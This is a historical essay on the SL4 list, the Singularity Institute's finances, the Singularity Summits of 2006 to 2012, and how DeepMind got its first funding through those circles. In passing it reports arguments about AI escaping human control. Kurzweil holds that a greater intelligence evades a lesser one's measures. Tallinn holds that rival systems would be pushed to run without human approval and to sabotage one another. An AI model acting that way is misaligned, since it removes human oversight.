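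Hibbard based his plan on a slow takeoff. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades after them, which would give the public time to become frightened and politicians time to act. He granted that regulation would come too late if this happened too quickly. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view of how fast it would happen could therefore reject Hibbard's policy without having a low opinion of voters.

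Some of the replies did express a low opinion of voters. Samantha Atkins wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy", and called Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard accused the Institute's side of "contempt for the democratic process" and said they reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

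The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's, which was about the competence of a legislature. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan gave everyone an equal share in the outcome, though nobody would vote. Hibbard chose the two messages as examples of what had annoyed him, so they do not show what most subscribers thought. He was still writing about the subject in 2023. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, includes an article from that year that called for transparency in AI and was turned down by two newspapers.

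### Ten thousand dollars

SIAI, which Hibbard feared would escape public control, could barely pay one salary. In May 2004, Emerson asked SL4 for major donors who would together match up to $10,000 in gifts, and one donor had pledged $2,000 (Emerson 2004, *The SIAI Voice*). All of the money, at most $20,000, would go towards a "subsistence salary" so that Yudkowsky could continue his research.

Emerson also thanked the donors of March and April by name. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200, and two other people $200 each. Five more gave a combined $280 a month. Donations for the two months came to about $9,200, three quarters of it from Evans.

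The budget was small, but Emerson told readers that the Institute still meant to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence. It was close enough to that goal to form a development team, which had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The Institute's policy was not to start any project that might endanger humanity until someone had proved that the result would be good for everyone. Yet in the same bulletin, in the spring of 2004, the Institute was still advising people who wanted to accelerate the Singularity to accelerate AI, and people who wanted to protect it to work on Friendly AI.

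In October 2000, a writer on the Extropians list judged that the Institute was not a considerable threat, partly because it had so few resources. By early 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), and the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the previous year's income.

### How the list ended

In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber remembers SL4 as the place where the community began. He recalls Yudkowsky arguing that AI was dangerous by default, and eventually convincing him. The names he associates with that time include Finney, More, Drexler, Hanson and Goertzel, but he isn't sure who was on the list. The archive clearly supports him about Goertzel and, at least for 2003, about Yudkowsky's argument, but in the autumn of 2000 Yudkowsky was still dismissing Minsky's warning.

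He also remembers the list starting to die down after a couple of years, though Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still exchanging long messages there in 2006. The rule against going over the basics did weaken. In October 2009 Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, tried once more to explain to another subscriber, John Clark, that the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop, is unsolvable only for computers with unlimited memory. A computer with *N* possible states must either stop within *N* steps or return to a state it has already been in, and then it will loop forever.

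Powell was right about that, but he then claimed the method could be practical, using a formula that squared the number of bits in memory. The number of states is actually 2 raised to the number of bits. For one kilobyte, his formula gives about 67 million, while the true figure has more than 2,400 digits. He said he had tried to explain the point to Clark several times before and it had never helped.

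By then Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a discussion site where readers could vote on posts. In March 2011 a subscriber suggested formally closing SL4, and followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. Few people replied. The subscriber unsubscribed soon afterwards, having seen only spam on the list since his last message.

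## What happened at the Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2012?

The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on superintelligence, was held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, while SL4 was still fairly busy. Several of the speakers had argued about the subject on mailing lists for years. The Summit became an annual event, which the Institute ran until 2012. It then passed to Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil had helped to found.

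Kurzweil was also the Summits' best-known speaker. His book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005, and he looked forward to a gradual merger of people and machines. The Institute feared a disaster unless somebody first worked out how to give a superintelligence good goals, yet for seven years it put on a largely optimistic conference.

### Was it Stanford's event or the Institute's?

A month before the conference, Yudkowsky (2006) sent SL4 the official press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned readers that seats were going fast. He also posted it to the Extropians' list. The release named Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about people and computers, as the host. The co-sponsors were Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a design studio called MINE, the Institute, a biotechnology company and the Stanford Transhumanist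 Association, which two freshmen had founded in 2004. The release did not list how much each sponsor paid. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006), presumably the Institute volunteer Michael Roy Ames, also named the Stanford programme as host.

*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, instead called the Institute the "principal driving force". Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, wrote in to correct this, conceding that it was partially accurate but insisting that the summit was a Stanford event, organised by the Symbolic Systems Program.

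Emerson was right about the formal arrangement, but the Institute had done much of the work. In February 2006 it finished a $200,000 fundraising drive, half of it matching money from Thiel. Organising the Summit was one stated use of the money, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopaedia article. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* reprints a blog post from the day that thanks Emerson for leading the effort with Kurzweil. The post's writer was probably in a position to know, since an attendee identified her in *Is the singularity near?* as Kurzweil's publicist.

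It is fairest to say that the Institute and Kurzweil organised the conference and Stanford hosted it. The Institute's later page on the conference, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as its founders and mentions Stanford only as the venue.

### Who disagreed at Stanford?

Admission was free and the hall held about 1,800 people. The publicist reported that it was full, with another 1,000 on the waiting list. Thiel and Emerson moderated. The speakers included Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky, who had all contributed to Hanson's discussion of the Singularity in 1998, as well as Drexler and the novelist Cory Doctorow.

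Kurzweil spoke first and predicted that by 2020, $1,000 would buy a personal computer with the power of a human brain. By the late 2020s, he said, artificial blood cells would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also predicted that within 15 years, medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. Those 15 years ended in 2021, when life expectancy was not rising anywhere near that fast.

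Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, followed him. The investor Steve Jurvetson recalled the next day in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds. Hofstadter also asked for a much more rigorous discussion of the subject. *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account, describes this as his best point. The attendee admitted that he could not yet see much science in the ideas he had heard, and added that Drexler looked very bored and did not come back after lunch.

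Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity. He showed videos of Stanley, his team's robot car, which had won a race across the desert, and presented it as the state of the art. The next race would take place on city streets under California traffic law.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben objected to the goal itself. Speaking from Maine through a life-size video link, he argued that people should aim to live, not to live forever, and that they were less happy than 50 years earlier. One blogger called this a shallow platitude. But according to another post that Fight Aging! collected, the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". A free conference on a university campus had evidently attracted many people who were not believers.

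Three days before the 2006 Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that he could find no speaker who planned to argue for regulating AI. McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, and Yudkowsky wanted to build a Friendly AI before governments had time to react. Hibbard thought James Hughes was the obvious person to argue for regulation, and Hughes spoke at the next Summit.

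### Seven years of programmes

| Year | Place | Some of the speakers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Bostrom, Drexler, More, Yudkowsky | Over 1,800 |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro, Goertzel, Yudkowsky | – |
| 2008 | San Jose | Kurzweil, Vinge, Peter Diamandis, Goertzel | – |
| 2009 | New York | Kurzweil, David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Thiel, Yudkowsky | Over 800 |
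| 2010 | San Francisco Bay Area | Kurzweil, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi, Yudkowsky | – |
| 2011 | New York | Kurzweil, Thiel, Wolfram, Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky | – |
| 2012 | San Francisco Bay Area | Kurzweil, Steven Pinker, Daniel Kahneman, Vinge, Hanson | – |

In August 2011 the Institute said that a Summit typically drew about 1,000 people. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the Institute's tax returns, repeats a claim that the 2010 Summit was the largest up to then, which can be true only if the 2006 Summit at Stanford is excluded.

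The count below uses MIRI's list of talks for all seven years to estimate how much of the conference was about the Institute's own concern. It classifies talks by title alone and leaves out welcomes, panels, debates, conversations, question sessions, an untitled follow-up by Kurzweil and a joint session of young entrepreneurs and researchers. "AI danger" means the title refers to the risks of advanced AI or to making it safe. "Building AI" covers making, measuring and forecasting machine intelligence, including attempts to copy the human brain. "Other" includes longevity, robotics, brain science, economics and general forecasts. "Unclear" is for titles that could belong to a talk about danger, such as Vinge's "Who's Afraid of First Movers?"

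| Year | Talks | AI danger | Unclear | Building AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2007 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 2009 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **All** | **126** | **7** | **12** | **29** | **78** |

Only seven talks, or one in 18, were clearly about AI danger. Including every talk with an unclear title would raise the share to about 15%. The Institute's own staff gave four of the seven, two by Yudkowsky and one each by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser. The only one in 2010 was by the roboticist David Hanson, on why characters are the key to Friendly AI, while Yudkowsky spoke that year on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". Kurzweil appeared in all seven years and Yudkowsky in five.

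Titles are a rough guide to what the talks were about. Yudkowsky's 2006 title, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", counts as unclear, although the question announced for the talk was how to shape the explosion for humanity's benefit. Bostrom's talk that year counts as danger because its title mentions existential risks, but the announced question was whether superintelligence would help to reduce them.

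The lists also have mistakes. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which covers the first six years, credits one speaker's 2007 talk to another and omits Yudkowsky's 2010 talk. But it includes the same six talks on danger for those years. No plausible way of classifying the talks by title would make AI danger the main subject of the Summits.

### Three meanings of one word

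The speakers often meant different things by "Singularity". Yudkowsky gave a short talk at the 2007 Summit to separate these meanings, and the Institute posted his written version on its blog that September. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

- **Accelerating change.** People expect the future to bring about as much change as they have already seen, but technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which allow fairly precise dates for future inventions, including AI. Kurzweil was the main advocate.
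- **Event horizon.** Human minds have produced all progress so far, so better minds would make a future that differs in kind. The strong claim is that predicting a superior mind takes a mind at least as good, and the future after its arrival is therefore absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence creates technology, and a technology that improves intelligence closes the loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the result is a superintelligence. Here Yudkowsky named Good and himself.

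The chain reaction depends heavily on that average. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, a single one sets off a series of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

improvements in all, and then the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, the series has no limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117. Hanson's old objection, that people make the easy improvements first, amounts to saying that the average falls as the work goes on and may drop below one.

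Yudkowsky thought that the three schools' core claims supported one another but that their strong claims conflicted. Someone who extends the trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the other two schools. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival, and the intelligence-explosion school holds that progress would have left the old curve long before 2099. He complained that people mashed the three together into "Singularity paste".

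The distinction between the three schools is useful, but some people fit more than one. Vinge had built his 1993 paper on Good's argument, and in 1998 he bet on a very hard takeoff, so he belongs to at least two. The strong event-horizon claim also proves less than it seems to, because a weak chess player cannot predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, but can predict quite confidently that it will win. LessWrong kept all three definitions in its reference pages and stated that the site mostly used "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

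### Would people merge with the machines?

Kurzweil was confident because he expected progress to follow a smooth curve. In the Stanford press release he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to be taken for a human. He wrote that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but a billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, or one roughly every 16 months if spread evenly from 2006 to 2045. In a hard takeoff, a similar rise happens within hours to months.

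Kurzweil did not think that people could simply keep a superintelligence under control. In a passage of his book that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's measures. The Institute agreed, but Kurzweil expected AI to be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", so that it would reflect human values "because it will be us".

This answer works only if people with implants keep up with machines that aren't connected to people. Yudkowsky had already argued in 1998 that AI would improve faster than enhanced brains. Hibbard pointed out that human values have led some people to make others miserable, and he worried that a few greatly enhanced people with all their competitive instincts intact might create a society that most people would not want. Kurzweil's case is much stronger if the thirty doublings take decades, since people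 would then have many chances to notice and correct mistakes.

Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, was much gloomier. He told Myers (2009), who covered the New York Summit for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*, that humans after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. At the same Summit, Kurzweil looked forward to brain implants that would extend memory and sharpen the senses, and the audience applauded wildly.

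The Institute's message was not always clear to outsiders. In the comments on Fight Aging! in 2006, a reader named Kip wrote that its members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. A supporter replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip asked why, then, they were trying to bring it about, and quoted the Institute's website, which still described its mission as accelerating the Singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He wrote that he was not confident that an intelligence explosion would go well or that it would go badly, and that the purpose was to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if so, to build it. Kip still saw a tension between the Institute's pessimism and its enthusiasm, understandably given those quotations.

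### Three men who wanted to save the world

At the New York Summit in October 2009, Vassar moderated a panel of Aubrey de Grey, an optimist who campaigned to end ageing; Yudkowsky, a worrier; and Thiel, who funded them both. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal generally critical of transhumanism, gave the most detailed account and wrote that the panel had no particular topic.

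Vassar asked Thiel, Yudkowsky and de Grey when each had realised that he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from an early age, and when he learned of the Singularity, joining in to "save the world" seemed natural. Yudkowsky shrugged and said that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". De Grey said he had hoped to become a great pianist until he reflected that there were already plenty, and was later horrified to discover that nobody was trying to stop ageing.

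Vassar then asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. De Grey chose existential risks other than ageing, using the term loosely, since ageing kills individuals but does not threaten the species. Yudkowsky would study human rationality, and Thiel would study competition, which he thought could go too far and crush people.

De Grey and Thiel's only real disagreement was about how to persuade people. De Grey wanted to embarrass those who defended ageing. Thiel thought this was a poor approach because people have different values and may have deep reasons for their beliefs. He preferred to explain himself patiently.

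The blogger did not report any argument about whether AI would kill everyone, but he may have missed one, since he skipped the end of the discussion as not especially noteworthy. He also disliked Yudkowsky, whose every remark he thought condescending, and found Thiel the most charming. He was no kinder to Kurzweil, the star of the conference. When the host introduced Kurzweil as the reason everybody was there, a few people tried to start a standing ovation, but The New Atlantis reported that "it doesn't take".

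### What did the Institute gain?

The Summits brought in some money, though less than the crowds suggest. According to *SIAI*, admission was free until 2008, and the 2007 conference cost $101,577. By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. For the 2010 Summit, Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised prices from $485 to $685 and described tickets as tax-deductible donations to the Institute. Students got $100 off, plus another $100 for each full-price friend they recruited, so a student who brought four friends early enough could attend for free.

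The conference produced its first surplus in 2010. In February 2011 the Institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the conference was slightly revenue-positive, according to interview notes on Open Philanthropy's website. Large gifts mattered far more to the Institute. In 2007 three men, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. Thiel had already been matching donations before the Stanford event, and Emerson attributed his interest to the Institute's aims and especially to Yudkowsky's work.

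The Institute probably gained more from the people who attended than from ticket sales. Two London hedge-fund managers told Myers that they had flown to New York for the weekend because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Hassabis and Legg, who both spoke in 2010, met Thiel through the Summit when they were looking for money for DeepMind. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Vassar boasted of coverage in TIME, Wired and The New York Times. The same plan listed Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to do important work related to the Institute's mission. Chalmers, a well-known philosopher of mind, published a long analysis of the intelligence explosion in an academic journal.

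Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was a more critical member of that audience. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend the Summit and encouraged his readers to consider going too.

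The speakers' prestige did not transfer easily to the Institute. Karnofsky told its staff in 2011 that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission. The staff replied by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. The association with Kurzweil also had a drawback, as at least one supporter complained that academics often could not tell Kurzweil's projects from the Institute's.

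Karnofsky said that his best next step would probably be a conversation with Tallinn, and they spoke by phone that May. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He thought the Institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI at all, and that the Summit was valuable for discussing and spreading such ideas.

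Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether he would rather see the Institute raise awareness or develop tools for safer AI. Tallinn answered that tools were clearly more valuable and compared the task to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, suspected the comparison was wrong. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

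## How did DeepMind and its first money come out of these circles?

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, had three founders. Demis Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer, Mustafa Suleyman was an old friend of his, and Shane Legg was a computer scientist from New Zealand. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, but Legg had known people in these circles for much longer. He had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and argued with Yudkowsky by e-mail. He wanted to build a superintelligence, although he thought it might kill everyone.

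### Legg before DeepMind

Legg worried about extinction, but he got his date for human-level AI from Kurzweil, the best-known optimist. He was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind in more than twenty years. In 2002 he came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he and Goertzel popularised, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

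In 2003 Legg went back to university to work under Marcus Hutter in Lugano. Hutter had defined AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act as well as any general agent can. Legg's argument with Yudkowsky on the AGI list was about AIXI. Yudkowsky said he knew of a fair, physically possible test that a version of AIXI with limited computing power would fail and a rational thinker would pass. Legg guessed that the test involved mathematical statements like those in Gödel's theorem, but Yudkowsky said it was something quite different.

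Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, used the theory behind AIXI to define intelligence itself. The score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. An agent scores well if it earns rewards in many environments, especially simple ones.

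The formula doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. A machine rewarded for curing diseases and one rewarded for making paperclips could get the same score. This fits the worriers' claim that intelligence and goals are independent, but it can't prove it, because Legg built that independence into his definition.

In the thesis, Legg also explained why nobody can simply program AIXI. No program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can produce, and one that could predict all sequences up to a given complexity would have to be about that complex itself. He still thought superintelligence was physically possible. Signals travel at up to 75 metres a second along nerve fibres and at about 300 million along the wires of a chip. He put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 signals a second, or 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times what the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could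 manage. If his figure was a hundred times too low, a fast enough machine would be about ten years away. He admitted he could not estimate when anyone would find the right algorithm, but concluded that even a small chance of success made it important to think seriously about the consequences.

The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for this research. The Institute's support came afterwards. A speaker's biography in Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence* says that Legg won the $10,000 "Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize" when he completed his doctorate. He also received another Swiss grant and moved to University College London, where he worked in a computational neuroscience unit.

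### How worried was he?

Legg took the danger seriously but disliked the Institute's answer to it. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the Institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design. He thought that "betting on one horse" would almost certainly fail. He would have preferred the Institute to become "a kind of AGI VC company" that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

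That October Legg gave a talk to about fifty people at a meeting of British transhumanists. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that the talk ended with a slide about what might happen in the early 2020s, which Legg called "the Halloween Scenario".

In a 2011 interview, after co-founding DeepMind, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress. When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction, he distinguished between extinction within a year or so of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For the first he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered germ a close second.

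His forecast of dates was also less settled than it looks. On the last day of 2011 he restated it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts in 2011, the peak is 14 years away and the mean 17. Its spread *s* then follows from

*s*² = ⅔ × ln(17/14) ≈ 0.13

This gives a 10% chance by about 2021, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The two forecasts have nearly the same median, but the second gives AI a much smaller chance of arriving late.

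Legg expected the human team that understood a human-level AI to scale it up first, whereas Yudkowsky pictured the machine rapidly improving itself without human help. After that, Legg thought, the machine might improve itself very fast or hardly at all. He thought it was hard to make AI safe before anyone knew how it would work, though some theory might help. He said there was too little awareness of the danger, but he also worried that if large companies or governments secretly panicked, the result might be an arms race.

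At DeepMind he told job applicants how soon he expected AGI and what it might do, partly to see how they would react. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Legg led the team working on AGI safety, and in 2023 he put the chance of solving that problem by 2028 at 70%.

### One minute with Peter Thiel

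Hassabis designed the hit game *Theme Park* as a teenager, ran his own game studio until 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build an AI. He and Legg met in London in 2009. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, says they met at a lecture on AI safety.

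DeepMind's founders needed an investor who didn't find AGI ridiculous. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, where he hoped for one minute with Thiel. His talk there in August 2010 was "an alibi". He told the audience that writing out all the rules of thought had failed, and that copying the brain cell by cell was like trying to understand a spreadsheet program by examining transistors. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep. The name DeepMind first appeared in public in a corner of his opening slide. Legg's talk was about measuring machine intelligence.

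Accounts differ on who deserves credit for winning Thiel's backing. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which follows The New York Times, says Hassabis caught Thiel's interest at a party at Thiel's home by talking about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder. Hodson's account doesn't mention Yudkowsky. These accounts are compatible, since the Institute's conference could have brought the men together, Yudkowsky could have helped with the introduction, and Hassabis could have persuaded Thiel. But only Hassabis, Legg, Thiel and Yudkowsky would know how much the introduction mattered.

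Hassabis formally founded the company on 15 November 2010. According to Hodson, it raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), dates Thiel's investment to 2010 and says he liked the company partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he would not invest more because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the first reason but found the second bizarre.

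Thiel was supporting the Institute at the same time, on a smaller scale:

| When | Money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel's matching gift to the Institute | $100,000 |
| 2007 | Gifts to the Institute from Thiel and two others | $323,000 |
| 2010 | Thiel's gift to the Institute | $250,000 |
| 2010 | Thiel's investment in DeepMind | £1.4 million (about $2.2 million) |
| 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | $600 million |
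| 2017 | DeepMind's loss for the year | £282 million |

Thiel's hedge fund also co-sponsored the first Summit, for an undisclosed sum. In 2010 he put roughly nine times as much into DeepMind as he gave to the Institute, but the amounts don't show which he believed in more, because the DeepMind money was an investment and the Institute money was a donation. Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, which on £1.4 million is a profit of about £70 million.

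Thiel doesn't seem to have been motivated mainly by fear of AI, although DeepMind found its money at a conference run by an organisation that worried about it. According to Hodson, Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

### Tallinn's one per cent

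Jaan Tallinn invested for nearly the opposite reason. He told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem of Friendly AI. That August he warned a conference of physicists in Copenhagen that AIs smarter than humans would wipe out humanity. An audience member wrote the next day, in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), that Tallinn had no doubt somebody would soon build such an AI.

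Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, though writers often describe him and Thiel as the company's first backers. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth about $6 million at the price Google paid.

Tallinn's e-mails to Karnofsky help explain why he bought a share in a company trying to build AI when he was so frightened of it. Karnofsky doubted that AI had to be dangerous. He imagined a system like Google Maps, which would work out the best plan for reaching a goal and show it to the user without carrying it out. Tallinn answered that it would be easy to add a loop that carried out the plans. He argued that if several groups had such systems, each would be under enormous pressure to make its own more powerful, to keep it running without waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others.

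Tallinn therefore cared a great deal about who the builders were. He told Karnofsky that the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. He thought that if anyone made the Institute's work irrelevant, it would probably be neuroscientists or AGI start-ups, and DeepMind fit both descriptions. Neither man mentions DeepMind in this exchange, so the link to Tallinn's investment is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

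The argument has an obvious problem. A careful company needs good people, fast computers and impressive results to stay ahead of careless ones, and all of these attract others to the field. If money from worried investors brings AGI forward by two years, it helps only if it makes AGI safer than two more years of research would have, and nobody in 2011 could calculate whether it would.

The founders asked for promises when they sold DeepMind. TBPN Digest says that the terms ruled out weapons and required an independent committee to oversee AGI. Hodson, citing an unnamed source, describes an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI. A second source told him that all three founders sat on the board. If so, it was not very independent. Mallaby conceded in his interview that Hassabis had since fallen short of the military promise.

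### Thiel against the altruists

Thiel eventually came to see some of the worriers as dangerous. *EA as Antichrist* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist "probably presents as a great humanitarian", a very great philanthropist and "an effective altruist". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many prioritize the risk from AI. The Spectator names Yudkowsky as one of the thinkers who inspired the movement.

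According to the essay, Thiel meant this as theology and not just as an insult. In its writer's summary, Thiel believes that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but bring about a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. People who want a world authority to hold AI back would then be helping to bring about what he fears.

His views have changed less than his alliances. In 2009, when he was funding the Institute, he already feared stagnation more than robots. The Institute still promised to build a superintelligence itself, so someone who wanted the Singularity soon could consistently support it. Such a person would find nothing to support in Yudkowsky's programme by 2025, when he was calling for a global ban on building one.

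### Did the worriers start the race?

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

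Altman helped found OpenAI, so he is a good witness on the last point. On DeepMind's funding, he was repeating what others had told him or what he had picked up in Silicon Valley. He was also teasing an opponent who expects AGI to kill everyone and would therefore find the claim especially annoying. The two had exchanged remarks in public two months earlier.

Yudkowsky has put much of the blame on Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He thinks the people working on AGI had been starting to cooperate and that the launch of OpenAI ruined it. One of his readers, paraphrasing him, says he has also admitted that his own work mainly got people interested in AI and made the situation worse. Another reader vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but could describe only his post complaining about Musk.

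The case against the worriers is strongest on money and introductions. In 2010 few investors would have listened to a plan to build AGI. The Institute had spent four years gathering people who would, and its most important donor provided 70% of DeepMind's first £2 million. Fear was also part of why Legg helped found the company and Tallinn invested in it. But the other 30% came from elsewhere, and Hassabis had been preparing for such a project since he was about twenty. Without the Summit he would probably have kept looking for money. The documents don't show whether DeepMind would then have started a year or two later, started with less money, or not started at all.

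There is much less evidence connecting the worriers with the research itself. DeepMind's early successes combined neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. University researchers had developed both over decades. In his thesis, Legg thanks Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, colleagues at his Swiss institute who later co-wrote the paper on DeepMind's first famous result, a program that taught itself to play Atari games. Yudkowsky's writings did not explain how to build such a program.

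The large sums came from Google, not the worriers. DeepMind lost about 200 times Thiel's investment in 2017 alone, and Google covered the loss. Google's co-founder Larry Page, whose father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, had said early in his career that he started the company to build AI. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011, three years before the purchase, that Google was already working on AGI. He quoted its lead AGI developer, Moshe Looks, as telling colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying". Looks had worked with Goertzel, so this project too had some connection to the old circle, but Google's interest in AI and its funding did not depend on anyone's warnings.

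OpenAI is better evidence for the charge, because a race needs more than one laboratory and Hassabis hoped there would never be a second serious one. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", yet Hassabis too believed that one elite team, working in seclusion, offered the best chance of safe superintelligence. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, supposedly to protect humanity, but lost to Google. In 2015 he attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then helped to launch a competitor. Mallaby's account may favour Hassabis, since the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Musk probably acted partly out of wounded pride, but even on a kinder reading, he helped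 to start another AI company because he feared what someone else's AI might do.

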